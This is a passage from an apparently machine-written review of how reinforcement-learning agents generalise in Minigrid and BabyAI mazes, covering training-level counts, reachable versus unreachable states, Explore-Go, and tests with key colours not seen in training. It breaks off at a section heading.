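The study describes what the first agent had learned as a "soft" lookup table, meaning one that tolerates small disturbances. In the terms used earlier, the agent recognises its levels, but fairly poorly, because it had learned only what to do near its usual routes. Justesen and colleagues' account of memorised action sequences therefore seems too narrow, at least for networks that observe the board at every step.

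Testing from a new start doesn't identify every agent that has memorised its training levels, however. One agent had trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, so it could only have memorised which objects gave a reward. It had also learned to find its way around, and it did well from new starts. These examples are single episodes that the researchers chose as illustrations, but on BASIC boards, too, agents that failed on new levels kept high average scores on old levels with random starts, and only separate test levels reliably revealed the memorisation.

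### Level counts in Minigrid

In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) plotted training and test scores against the number of levels for four Minigrid tasks. Two are MultiRoom tasks, with chains of seven and twelve rooms. The other two come from ObstructedMaze, one of which resembles an extended DoorKey with a hidden key and a blocked door.

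In all four, agents trained on 1,000 levels scored about as well on new levels as on the training levels, while sets of 70 to 300 levels were too small for this. The agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps with a method that combined imitation learning with a bonus for exploring.

It isn't obvious why RandomMazes needed at least 64 times as many levels. Andres and colleagues say that Minigrid levels vary less than Procgen's, where the gap closes only above 10,000 levels, and they may also vary less than those in RandomMazes. The RandomMazes agents saw images, while Minigrid agents receive object codes, but this is a less likely reason because smaller observations led to similar overfitting. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maze.

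Experiments in other environments have given similar numbers. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), based on a dungeon game, found that the gap became narrow with at least 1,000 training seeds. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found it close to zero at about 1,000 levels. But the number needed depends on the task. In the ball-throwing task, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau needed only five seeds, but when they added four more boxes and a number indicating the right one, 100 seeds were too few.

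The figure doesn't apply to DoorKey either. On the 8 × 8 grid, 1,000 seeds cover nearly all of the 300 layouts, so the gap would close even for an agent that only recognised layouts. A meaningful curve would need the 16 × 16 grid, or a split by layout with far fewer training levels.

Work from 2025 still relies on small training sets to produce failures. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained each of its Minigrid agents on a single level of SimpleCrossing, a task with walls to get past but no keys, and tested it on 1,000 others. The aim was to predict from a network's weights how well it would generalise, and training on one level gave a wide spread of test scores to predict. SimpleCrossing has few possible levels, so the researchers added random noise to the observations to make sure the test levels were new. However, a repeated layout is not new to an agent that recognises layouts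 and tolerates a little noise. Comparing the levels themselves would have shown whether any layouts were repeated.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on one or a few layouts of custom Minigrid tasks and tested them on unseen ones. It also varied the number of training layouts for Skipper, an agent that plans ahead. In one task, the agent has to work out from the layout whether to fetch a sword or a shield first.

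Training on a handful of layouts is still a standard way to make an agent overfit, but the early counts of how many layouts an agent needs have held up less well. Those counts depend on the maze, network and training time, and the CoinRun comparison shows how far a better network alone can lower them. Neither 2025 study establishes how many layouts a current method needs in a key-and-door maze.

### When a gap does not mean memorising

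Several things besides memorising can cause a large gap, or can lower the test score in ways that look similar.

Low scores on new levels can also come from too little training, which is the easiest cause to overlook. Justesen and colleagues trained some of their Zelda agents on a new level in every episode. Their generator could produce at least 100 million levels, so the agents had almost nothing to memorise. After 60 million steps, the agents trained on the hardest setting averaged 0.27 on medium levels, slightly below the score for random play. After 100 million steps, they averaged 3.05. Andres and colleagues saw a milder case in the twelve-room task, where they trained agents to imitate recorded solutions of 100 levels and then scored them across all levels. Raising the number of training updates from 3,000 to 10,000, with the same recordings, lifted the average from about 0.2 to 0.35.

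Continuing to train the agent can show whether a low test score comes from too little training. If the test score rises, the agent hadn't finished learning. If it falls while the training score holds, too little training can't be the reason. *Rogue-Gym* (2019), which used dungeons from another computer game, Rogue, found such a decline with 10 and 20 training dungeons. With 40, its baseline agent's test score stayed level.

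Weak exploration usually shows up in the training score first, since an agent that never finds the goal earns nothing on the training levels either. A tight time limit makes this worse. In the twelve-room task, the best route takes about 93 steps on average and the limit is 240. An agent that nearly reaches the goal scores zero, just like one that never left the first room. Andres and colleagues had agents that failed to learn under this limit even with 10,000 training levels, but the same method worked when the researchers doubled the limit. Starting training episodes from random tiles also helps, because the agent then learns the whole of each layout. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* did this to speed up training.

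An agent that sees only part of the board and has limited memory may search the same corner twice, even if it has learned what keys and doors do. Adding memory is a poor way to test for this, because memory can also help an agent overfit. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) added a memory unit to agents in a maze game with 200 training levels. Agents trained to explore as widely as possible improved, while agents trained to maximise reward got worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Showing the agent the full board is a better control. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues' agents saw the full board but still averaged −0.1 on new boards after training on ten, so forgetting what was out of sight can't explain their gap.

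Training the same network on unlimited levels, with the same memory and number of steps, checks much of this at once. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) trained this way on MultiRoom, with a fresh level in every episode. Levels hardly ever recur there, so a low score can't come from memorising them. In RandomMazes, the unlimited run solved 99.4% of new mazes, so the network, its memory and its 256 million steps were sufficient. The 24-point gap when training on 1,000 mazes must therefore come from the limited number of mazes.

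Even that doesn't show that the agent memorised its training levels, because a small training set can also leave out some door and key positions and so teach a real rule that is too narrow. On the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, a set of ten random training levels has an 11% chance of missing any given door row. About 55% of new levels will have the key on a tile where none of the ten had one, compared with about 4% after training on 100 levels. An agent that fails on those levels may have learned to fetch keys only from places where it has seen them. An experimenter who can use only a few training levels can avoid this problem by choosing them so that every door row and key tile appears at least once, and then testing on new combinations. If the agent still fails, and the runs above have excluded the other causes, memorising is the most plausible explanation left.

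## Moved keys and doors

The mildest way to change a maze between training and test is to move its objects while keeping the rules, colours and grid size the same. Moving the key is a different test from moving the door, because during training an agent can carry a key to a new tile but has no action that moves a door.

### Reachable and unreachable states

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions can lead to it from at least one starting state used in training, and unreachable otherwise. A state is the whole situation at one moment, including the walls, the objects and the agent's position. A test episode that starts in a reachable state can therefore only visit reachable states.

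Passing a reachable test is weak evidence of generalisation, because a lookup table with the right action for every reachable state would also pass it perfectly. Kaubek (2024) concludes in *Investigation into the Effect of Replay Buffer Diversity on Generalizability* that experimenters need an additional test set of states that the agent could not have reached in training.

Failure on a reachable test is easier to interpret. The agent could have reached the tested situation during training but may never have done so, because trained agents tend to settle on short routes and stop visiting the rest of the board. Failure therefore suggests that the agent lacked experience that more exploration could have supplied.

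Whether a test is reachable is separate from whether it is in-distribution. Suppose an agent trains on ten DoorKey seeds, none of which has the wall in column 4 and the door in row 2. A new seed with this combination is in-distribution, but the agent can't reach it from any of the training levels. Conversely, the stock generator never starts a level with the door open and the key in the right room, but an agent can reach that state by carrying the key through the door and dropping it.

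### What an agent can rearrange in DoorKey

That example depends on the drop action, which DoorKey keeps although the Farama Foundation marks it as unused. In the code that all Minigrid tasks share, drop puts the carried object on the tile in front of the agent if that tile is empty. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) also lists drop among the actions in its Minigrid experiments, which include DoorKey. A few lines of code will check it on any installation:

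```python
import gymnasium as gym
import minigrid
from minigrid.core.world_object import Key

env = gym.make("MiniGrid-DoorKey-8x8-v0").unwrapped
env.reset(seed=0)
env.carrying = Key("yellow")
env.grid.set(*env.front_pos, None)      # clear the tile ahead
env.step(env.actions.drop)
print(env.grid.get(*env.front_pos), env.carrying)
```

If drop works, the last line prints a key object followed by `None`.

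While the door is still locked, an agent with a working drop action can pick up the key, put it on any tile of the left room, then walk to any other tile there and face any direction. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that two tasks can share states if the agent can manipulate one to resemble the other. In DoorKey, the agent can turn any level into any other with the same wall column and door row.

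The 20,400 levels of the 8 × 8 grid fall into 20 groups, one for each pair of wall column and door row. The stock generator draws each pair with equal probability, so the chance that a new seed has a pair that appears in none of the *k* training seeds is (1 − 1/*P*)^*k*, where *P* is the number of pairs.

| Grid | Pairs | Unreachable after 10 seeds | After 100 seeds | After 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
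| 5 × 5 | 2 | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | 16% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 8 × 8 | 20 | 60% | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 156 | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |

After 100 seeds on the 8 × 8 grid, about two thirds of new seeds have a layout that the agent has never been given, but it could have built nearly all of those layouts by moving a key. An experimenter who wants unreachable levels has to hold out door rows, wall columns or pairs of the two, not just key tiles.

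Without the drop action, the agent can never put the key down once it picks it up, so a level with the key on a new tile becomes unreachable. Because the action is labelled "unused", someone might well remove it as a harmless simplification and make the moved-key test harder without noticing.

The standard reward also complicates matters slightly, because it falls with the number of steps. A situation that the agent creates on step 300 is therefore worth less than the same situation at the start of an episode. For this reason, *Topological Experience Replay* replaced the standard reward with a fixed reward at the goal and a penalty of 1 for every other step.

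### A goal on a new tile

*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) describes an early experiment with unreachable positions on a simpler board. Agents trained on 7 × 7 grids with an outer wall, no inner walls and one reward tile. They could move left, right, up or down, and had 100 moves to reach the reward. Each agent trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 boards and was then tested on ten others, with the reward on tiles where it had never been in training. No action moves the reward, so the agent could not reach any test state from a training board. Charniak repeated each experiment 20 times with new boards.

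The study compared five methods:

- Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate.
- REINFORCE learns a probability for each action and draws its actions at random from those probabilities.
- The next version keeps REINFORCE but redraws the map so that the agent is always at the centre.
- Another adds symmetry, so that whatever the network learns about one direction also applies to the other three and to mirror images.
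- The last also rewards the agent for spreading its choices over several actions, which widens the range of states it visits.

The figures are the percentages of test boards solved.

| Training boards | Q-learning | REINFORCE | Agent-centred map | With symmetry | With spread choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 28 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 7 | 24 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 88 | 97 | 100 |
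| 2 | 5 | 20 | 62 | 91 | 96 |
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 35 | 89 | 94 |

(These come from the study's tables. Its running text gives somewhat different figures for the two middle methods.)

The Q-learning agents mostly got stuck in loops. On one tile the highest estimate was for moving up, on the tile above it was for moving down, and the agent went back and forth until time ran out. An agent trained with a single reward tile tended to head for that tile even after the reward had moved. With the agent on the same tile, the network received almost the same input from the test board as from the training board.

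The study has no random baseline. On this board, an agent that moves at random needs about 56 moves on average to get from one tile to another, and would solve roughly 80% of the tests within the limit. Q-learning and plain REINFORCE therefore did far worse than chance, and the agent-centred map's 90% success rate is only a little better than chance. Its short routes are better evidence for the method, since agents trained on 16 boards took only 2.3 moves more than necessary on the boards they solved.

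Symmetry helped most when there was little training data. With a single training board it raised the success rate from 35% to 89%, and the solved boards took 1.5 extra moves on average. But the task suits these methods unusually well. In an empty room the right move is always towards the reward, and Charniak's network could represent that rule with one layer of weights after encoding the objects. In DoorKey the right direction also depends on whether the agent has the key and where the gap in the wall is, so these scores are a poor guide to how the same methods would do there.

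### Four rooms with new doorways

In 2023, Weltevrede and colleagues at Delft used FourRooms, a Minigrid task with inner walls in which the agent walks through open doorways to a goal, with no keys or locks. They shrank the grid to 9 × 9 and trained a Q-learning agent on 40 starts. They then built two matched test sets. For the first, reachable set, they changed only the agent's tile and direction in each training level. For the second, they took those levels and replaced the doorways with an arrangement absent from training, which made every level unreachable.

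All the agents trained for 500,000 steps. Random exploration decreased gradually, over the first 50,000 steps for some agents and over as many as 500,000 for others. Longer exploration hardly affected the training score, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally. It also raised the score, averaged over 100 runs, on both the reachable and the unreachable test levels. The agent had practised more of the states it would meet in the reachable levels, which explains the gain there. The gain on unreachable levels is harder to explain, because the agent could not have seen those doorways in training however long it explored.

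To find where in the network this gain came from, the researchers froze the early layers of trained agents and retrained the rest on narrow data from near-optimal routes. The networks recovered their earlier test scores on both sets, and those that had explored more before their early layers were frozen still did better. Wider exploration apparently improved how the early layers represent a board.

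This design would transfer well to DoorKey. An experimenter could test the agent with the key moved in each training level, then with the door moved as well. An agent that passes the first test but fails the second has learned its training levels thoroughly but not how to handle a new door position. The comparison should again use regret.

### Why wandering first helps

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, suggest an explanation for the gain on unreachable levels. They use a small cross-shaped board with the goal in the centre. Each of four training levels starts the agent on a different arm and has its own background colour. On the shortest routes, each colour always goes with the same action, so the agent can learn to pick its action by colour. A PPO agent solved all four levels but did not reliably reach the goal on a white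 background. If the agent also practises from the other arms, every colour occurs with every action, and colour no longer predicts the correct action.

A door's position could mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose only one training level has its door in row 2, and the agent always starts below that row. A door in row 2 then predicts that the agent should go up. If the agent also practises from row 1, above the door, that prediction fails, and the agent has to compare its own row with the door's. That comparison would also work when the door is in a row the agent has never seen it in.

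Explore-Go, the method that came out of this work, makes the agent practise from more places:

1. At the start of each training episode, draw a number of steps at random between 0 and a fixed maximum.
2. For that many steps, let an exploration policy move the agent around, ignoring the reward.
3. Treat wherever the agent ends up as the start of the episode, and clear any memory it has.
4. Let the agent try to solve the level from there, and train it only on this part.

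In FourRooms, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, whose doorway arrangements did not appear in training. Explore-Go used up to 50 exploratory steps per episode, in episodes of at most 100 steps. It improved the test scores of both PPO and a Q-learning agent, even though the exploratory steps counted towards the same total of 8 million. PPO's training score got slightly worse.

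The kind of exploration also matters. Explore-Go generalised better than a method that keeps exploring throughout training, even though that method visited a larger share of the possible states and actions. The other method's estimates of future reward were also less accurate. Q-learning bases each estimate partly on its estimate for the next state, and exploration often leads to states where the agent has rarely tried the actions it would now choose. Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the agent plays on from the new start and sees what its own actions lead to. When the researchers added the exploratory steps to the training data, both the estimates and the test score got worse. They acknowledge that these comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of inaccurate estimates, which seems right because the methods also train on different states.

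Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze based on the game *Doom*, where training used 4 goal positions and the test used 14. With images as input, it clearly helped in at least one of two robot-control tasks, but with a short list of measurements, its advantage across both tasks was slight and possibly due to chance. Most of these tasks involve reaching a target. DoorKey would add a difficulty because the agent can't relock a door that the exploration policy has unlocked. With too many exploratory steps, the agent would mostly practise walking to the goal, so an experimenter should check how often episodes still begin with a locked door.

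The most recent FourRooms figures come from *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025). PPO with Explore-Go averaged 0.92 on training levels and 0.74 on test levels. Distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the trained agent's action probabilities, narrowed this gap. Averaging ten such copies worked better than using one, and one of these ensembles scored 0.84 on test levels. Copying from more varied starts also improved the result. An ensemble trained this way on Explore-Go data did significantly better than the original agent and needed only about 12% more steps in the environment.

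The 2025 study also proves a limit on how far such an ensemble can fall short of the best possible policy. The limit shrinks as the number of copies grows and as the training levels cover more of the variation in the test. But the proof assumes that the networks are infinitely wide and that the test levels are symmetrical versions of the training levels, such as rotations. FourRooms doesn't appear to meet the symmetry condition, so the support for ensembles there comes from the experiment.

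### Familiar views of a new door

Whether a moved door is in a new place for the network depends on what the agent sees. If the agent sees a full map with fixed coordinates, a door in a new row appears in a part of the input where there was never a door during training. *Topological Experience Replay* gave its DoorKey agents this kind of view, a small picture of the whole board from above. An agent-centred map shows positions relative to the agent, so a door directly ahead appears in the same place in the input wherever it is on the board. In Charniak's experiment, switching to an agent-centred map was enough by itself to raise the success rate with 16 training boards from 28% to 90%.

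Minigrid's default view turns with the agent and hides whatever is behind walls and closed doors. In a 16 × 16 DoorKey level, an agent that holds the key and faces the locked door sees the dividing wall in front of it and three tiles to either side. If the door is in any row from 4 to 11, the outer wall is out of view, and the agent receives the same 147 numbers whichever of those rows the door is in. The column of the dividing wall doesn't change these numbers either. So 96 of the 156 possible pairs of wall column and door row look identical at that moment, and an agent without memory that has learned to open one of these doors can open them all.

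A state with the door in a held-out row is therefore unreachable in training, but the agent may have already seen an identical view of a door in another row. The test still measures whether the agent can find the door, since its views on the way there may be new. The effect is weaker on the 8 × 8 grid because the outer wall is always in view on one side, so each of the five door rows looks slightly different from in front of the door.

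Results on the same task can differ solely because the agents see the grid differently. *Improving generalization in reinforcement learning through forked agents* (2022) ran FourRooms with the default partial view, the 2023 Delft study used a full map centred on the agent, and the 2024 study used a full picture of the grid, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

An experimenter who moves the door in DoorKey should train one agent with the default agent-centred view and another with the full fixed map, on the same levels. If both pass on unreachable door positions, the result doesn't depend on the agent-centred view. If only the default-view agent passes, the most likely explanation is that its view made the new doors look like old ones, provided the full-map agent also solves new key positions behind familiar doors. Without that check, the full-map agent's failure could just mean that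 it needed more training.

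## Keys in a colour never seen in training

Repainting a key, unlike moving a door, doesn't change the route through a level. If an agent fails only because the key has a new colour, the colour must have affected its choice of actions. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) calls it observational overfitting when an agent comes to depend on parts of the observation that don't affect how the environment works.

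They model each observation as a combination of two functions of the state *s*: *f*(*s*), which is the same in every level and contains the information the agent needs, and *g*(*s*), which changes from level to level and contains nothing that helps in a new one. For a key whose colour has changed, *f* would cover the types and positions of the objects, and *g* would cover the key's colour.

Song and colleagues give the example of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where an on-screen timer and scoreboard advance as the character does. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the full training target of 5,000 points. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, one network's average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 and another's from 1,130 to 1,250.

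A key's colour is a poorer cue than a timer because it doesn't change during an episode and so can't indicate progress. One might therefore expect an agent to ignore the colour.

### Red and green in training, grey in the test

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, tested this in Minigrid on 5 × 5 grids. They trained agents on 48 levels, half with a red key and half with a green one, then averaged the reward over 50 test levels each for red, green and grey keys. The agents saw a 5 × 5 patch of tiles and had no memory. Ten training runs used PPO and ten used the researchers' own method, invariant policy optimisation (IPO), with 120,000 steps per run. The figures after ± are standard deviations across each method's ten runs.

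| Method | Red (training colour) | Green (training colour) | Grey (new colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 ± 0.004 | 0.94 ± 0.005 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

Sonar and colleagues describe the levels as differing only in the colour of the key. This can't be quite right under Minigrid's usual rule, because a key opens only a door of its own colour. Either the door changed colour with the key, or the researchers changed the rule. Neither the paper nor the front page of their released code gives the door's colour, but the function that builds the grid would show it.

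If the door was also grey, the test presented two unfamiliar objects, and an agent could have fetched the key but failed to recognise the door. An agent without memory may also fail to recognise that it is carrying the grey key, because its only evidence is the key shown in its own tile of the Minigrid view. Separate counts of keys collected and doors opened would show whether agents failed before or after picking up the key.

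The paper doesn't name the level generator either, but the 250-step limit matches DoorKey's default for this size (10 × 5²), so the researchers probably used or adapted the stock generator. That generator can make only 48 different 5 × 5 levels, in six layouts. With 24 random draws per colour, each layout has about a 99% chance of appearing with a red key, and the same chance with a green one. The grey keys would then almost always have been in familiar layouts. This makes a failure easy to attribute to colour, but an agent that had memorised all six layouts without using colour could have passed.

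### One policy per colour

IPO is based on the idea that a policy should work for reasons that hold in every training domain, which here means every key colour used in training. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns an observation into features, and a policy π, which turns those features into an action. In every training domain, π must score at least as high as any other policy that uses the same features. If Φ discards the key's colour, the same policy can be best for both red and green keys.

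To search for such a policy, Sonar and colleagues adapted a technique from supervised learning that treats the domains as players in a game:

1. Give each colour its own network. For any observation, each network produces one score per action.
2. Average the two networks' scores and convert the averages into probabilities. The agent acts on this averaged policy in every level, whatever the key's colour.
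3. Play red levels, and use PPO to change the red network so that the averaged policy earns more there. Keep the green network fixed.
4. Play green levels and change the green network in the same way, with the red one fixed.
5. Repeat.

The game settles at a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can raise the score in its own colour by changing alone. In the key experiment, the researchers set Φ to pass the observation through unchanged, so both networks still received the colours.

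Suppose the key is above the agent in most of the red training levels, so the red network learns to favour going up whenever a key is in view. Its scores also carry half the weight in green levels, where the key is as often below the agent as above it and this preference reduces reward. The green network therefore learns opposing scores, which also apply in the red levels and weaken the preference there. Training can converge only on an averaged policy that works for both colours.

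But this argument fails for habits tied to one colour. If the red network tends to go up only when the key is red, the habit never appears in green levels, so the green network has nothing to counteract. The averaged policy could use separate routines for red and green keys, score perfectly on both, and still be an equilibrium, yet do anything when the key is grey. Sonar and colleagues argue that a colour-blind policy remains possible without Φ and that training should in principle be able to find it, but this does not show that training is more likely to produce that policy than a colour-specific one.

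A control problem designed by Song and colleagues gives the method better support. A controller tries to keep 20 quantities near zero. It receives complete information about them, along with 1,000 distractor numbers calculated from them by a formula that changes between domains. A distractor that helps in one domain misleads in another, which gives the averaging a conflict between domains to act on. After training on five domains, IPO had a cost of 52.3 in a new one, compared with 78.6 for ordinary gradient descent and 64.5 for gradient descent with a larger policy. With only 100 distractors, though, the larger policy beat IPO, at 36.3 against 42.5.

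More training domains also helped without IPO. The cost of ordinary gradient descent fell from 97.7 with two domains to 68.8 with ten. Sonar and colleagues suggest generating extra key colours automatically to improve IPO, but the extra colours might help PPO just as much.

The key experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of taking turns. IPO used half of PPO's learning rate and two networks instead of one. Averaging several policies can improve generalisation by itself, as it did in Weltevrede and colleagues' FourRooms experiment. A fairer baseline would average two PPO networks, each trained on both colours at the lower learning rate.

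### What a score of 0.80 could mean

With a 250-step limit, the number of steps behind a successful episode's score is

steps = (1 − score) × 250 / 0.9.

A score of 0.94 means about 17 steps. The shortest routes through the stock 5 × 5 levels average about ten steps, for a best possible score of about 0.965, so the agents were somewhat slow even with familiar colours. (They sometimes had to turn round to find the key.)

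PPO's score of 0.80 on grey keys could mean that the agents solved every level slowly, in about 56 steps, or that they solved 85% of levels at the usual speed and ran out of time in the rest. IPO's 0.85 could likewise mean about 42 steps in every level, or success in about 90% of them. Solving every level slowly would suggest that the agents wander until they happen to pick up the key, which is easy enough in a room of three tiles. Solving most levels quickly and failing the rest would suggest that they recognise a grey key from only some positions.

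The success rate would distinguish an agent that always takes about 56 steps from one that solves 85% of levels at normal speed. The share of levels solved within 30 steps would be a useful addition. The slower agent would solve every level but none within 30 steps, while the other would score close to 85% on both measures.

The difference between the methods is also less certain than it looks from the averages. The means differ by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Nine PPO runs at 0.84 and one at 0.46, for example, would give the mean of 0.80 and standard deviation of 0.12 in the table, and nine of those ten runs would nearly match IPO's average. IPO's smaller spread is the stronger result, although a single bad PPO run could account for most of that too.

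### Grey is also the number 5

In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*, red is 0, green is 1, blue is 2, purple is 3, yellow is 4 and grey is 5. Sonar and colleagues chose grey because its number is farthest from those of the training colours.

The size of the number matters because a network multiplies its inputs by weights. Take a unit in the first layer that looks at one tile and calculates

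0.2 × type − 0.2 × colour,

with any negative result set to 0. Keys are type 5 and walls are type 2. The unit outputs 1.0 for a red key, 0.8 for a green key and 0 for a grey wall, which makes it useful for telling keys from walls. But for a grey key it also outputs 0.

In this example, a low colour number helps to distinguish a key from a wall during training, so colour isn't purely a nuisance feature. Grey isn't a wholly new input either, because every wall tile already contains grey's colour number, 5. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, a grey key is closer to a new pairing of familiar values than to extrapolation. A blue key would better test a colour number the network has never received, provided nothing else in the training levels is blue.

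A one-hot code removes the numerical order of the colours by replacing the colour number with six inputs, one for each colour. The input for the object's colour is 1 and the rest are 0. If blue never appears in training, its input is always 0, so training doesn't adjust its weights, which normally keep their small random starting values. A blue key then adds some noise to the network's calculations, but the input for "key" is the same as in training.

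Rendered pixels change which colours are similar. The same source file lists the red, green and blue intensities that Minigrid uses to draw each colour. The table gives each new colour's distance from the nearer of the two training colours. For pixels, this is the straight-line distance between the two colours' intensities.

| New key colour | Distance in integer code | Distance in pixel colour |
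|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 361 |
| Purple | 2 | 245 |
| Yellow | 3 | 255 |
| Grey | 4 | 210 |

Grey is the farthest colour in integer code and the nearest in pixels, while blue is the reverse. In a one-hot code, all four colours are equally far away. These distances are only a rough guide to how hard a colour will be for a network, because the network also learns from the key's shape and from other objects. Still, they show that the hardest unseen colour depends on the encoding.

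An experimenter could train on red and green keys, once with integer colour codes and once with one-hot codes, and test all four remaining colours each time. If the score falls steadily from blue to grey with integers but not with one-hot codes, the size of the number is the likely cause. Sonar and colleagues tested only grey and only with integers, so their results can't distinguish an effect of number size from a more general difficulty with new colours.

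### When the agent needs the colour

If a level has two keys and only the one that matches the door's colour opens it, an agent whose representation discards colour can only guess which key to use.

An agent that ignores colour might still solve nearly every level if the time limit is generous, because it could try one key, drop it and fetch the other. The success rate would then not show the problem. The first key picked up after the agent has seen the door is a better measure, because this agent would choose correctly about half the time.

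A modified 8 × 8 DoorKey would have enough space for this test. With six colours, there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of a matching key and a decoy. An experimenter could hold out these six:

- red match, green decoy
- green match, blue decoy
- blue match, purple decoy
- purple match, yellow decoy
- yellow match, grey decoy
- grey match, red decoy

Each colour still appears in training as the match with four different decoys and as the decoy with four different matches. An agent that has memorised which key to take for each pair will have to guess on the held-out pairs. Passing doesn't prove that the agent compares the key with the door, because it could have learned six separate rules, such as "red door, take the red key", which would also work with new decoys.

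Removing one colour from training altogether tests for this. Without purple, 20 pairs remain for training and 10 are available for testing, with purple as the match in five and as the decoy in the other five. The two halves need separate scores. An agent that avoids any unfamiliar key would get every purple-decoy level right and every purple-match level wrong, and its average would look like guessing. (All of this assumes that the matching rule stays fixed. Locks whose working colour changes during a test pose a different problem.)

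Minigrid's LockedRoom uses colour as information in a similar way, but also names the colours in its mission text. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the mission as a template with spaces for the colours of the key, the room that holds it and the locked door. The key and the locked door must match, so the same kind of split could hold out pairs of door colour and room colour.

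### New combinations in BabyAI

The most direct recent tests of unseen colour-object combinations come from BabyAI. Standard BabyAI doesn't let users choose which combinations appear in training and which in the test. In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) solved this by filtering seeds. In four of their tasks, they reserved for testing every seed whose instruction mentioned a red box, yellow box, green ball, blue ball, purple key or grey key. This left 12 of the 18 combinations for training, which still included every colour and object type.

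Five networks were trained with PPO, with two runs each, and tested on 512 held-out episodes per task. The networks received the standard integer codes. In the ActionObjDoor task, the instruction is to pick up an object, go to it or open a door. In PickupLoc, the agent must pick up an object that the instruction identifies by colour, type and location. The table shows the share of test episodes solved and the generalisation gap in average reward.

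| Network | ActionObjDoor: solved | ActionObjDoor: gap | PickupLoc: solved | PickupLoc: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No processing before memory | 42% | 0.45 | 70% | 0.11 |
| Convolutional, instruction added late | 46% | 0.45 | 83% | 0.03 |
| Convolutional, instruction adjusts the filters' output | 4% | 0.70 | 9% | 0.42 |
| Attention between words and observation | 77% | 0.21 | 55% | 0.14 |
| Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues' modular network | 100% | −0.01 | 98% | −0.01 |

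The modular network divides the observation into parts and selects one of a small set of learned rules for each part. Its memory, which includes the instruction, influences which rules it selects.

Each network had only two runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. All five networks used PPO and the same split, so PPO doesn't always fail on new combinations. The network that solved only 4% of ActionObjDoor episodes had averaged about 0.74 on its training instructions, so it had learned the task but could not apply what it had learned to the new combinations.

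Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues conclude that mixing the instruction with the observation early makes generalisation worse, but their results only partly support this. In ActionObjDoor, the early-mixing variant had a gap of 0.11, while two late-mixing variants had none. In PickupLoc, however, the early-mixing variant solved 88% of test episodes, while the late-mixing variants solved 59% and 74%.

The filter checks only the instruction, so purple keys could still appear in training levels as distractors. An agent may therefore have seen many purple keys without ever being told to fetch one, and the test measures its response to new instructions more than to new colours. Training may even have taught some agents to walk past purple keys.

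McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025), in *FOSSIL*, avoided filtering by rewriting BabyAI's generator. Their version chooses the instruction first and builds the level around it, which let them control the colours and test goal colours never seen in training separately from unseen pairings of colour and shape. The agents saw pixels and learned by imitating about 12,000 recorded solutions for each training task. In some versions, two thirds of the recordings contained random mistakes, and the agents also received feedback on their actions as sentences, numerical rewards or both.

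Agents without feedback solved 15–17% of tasks with unseen pairings and about 14% with unseen colours. Agents with feedback solved 68–72% and 67–69%, respectively. Unseen colours were barely harder than unseen pairings, although Kirk and colleagues expected wholly new colours to be particularly difficult. The difference may have been small because a pretrained language model encoded the instructions, so an unseen colour word wasn't entirely new to the system.

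McCallum and colleagues list several of their success rates for the new pairings as results on in-distribution tasks too, so it is hard to say how much the new pairings lowered performance. Their PPO baseline did no better than random, probably because it had not learned the task at all. It had at most 36,000 training episodes, while PPO in the original BabyAI experiments needed at least 1.4 million for similar tasks.

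In *ASPECT* (2026), a method that uses language to transfer a trained policy solved an average of 8.8 out of 10 Minigrid tasks that had a new object and blue walls. A standard agent with 50,000 steps of extra training solved 6.2, and one trained until it stopped improving solved 9.8. The object and the walls changed together, so either or both could have caused the failures.

The high success rates in McCallum and colleagues' experiment are also hard to interpret because agents apparently still received feedback during the test. Agents trained with sentences alone did far worse when the researchers removed this feedback. An agent could therefore pick up the wrong object, receive a sentence marking the mistake, and try another. As with the two keys, the first object the agent picks up would be better evidence of whether it had understood the new colour.

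## Mazes from outside the training generator

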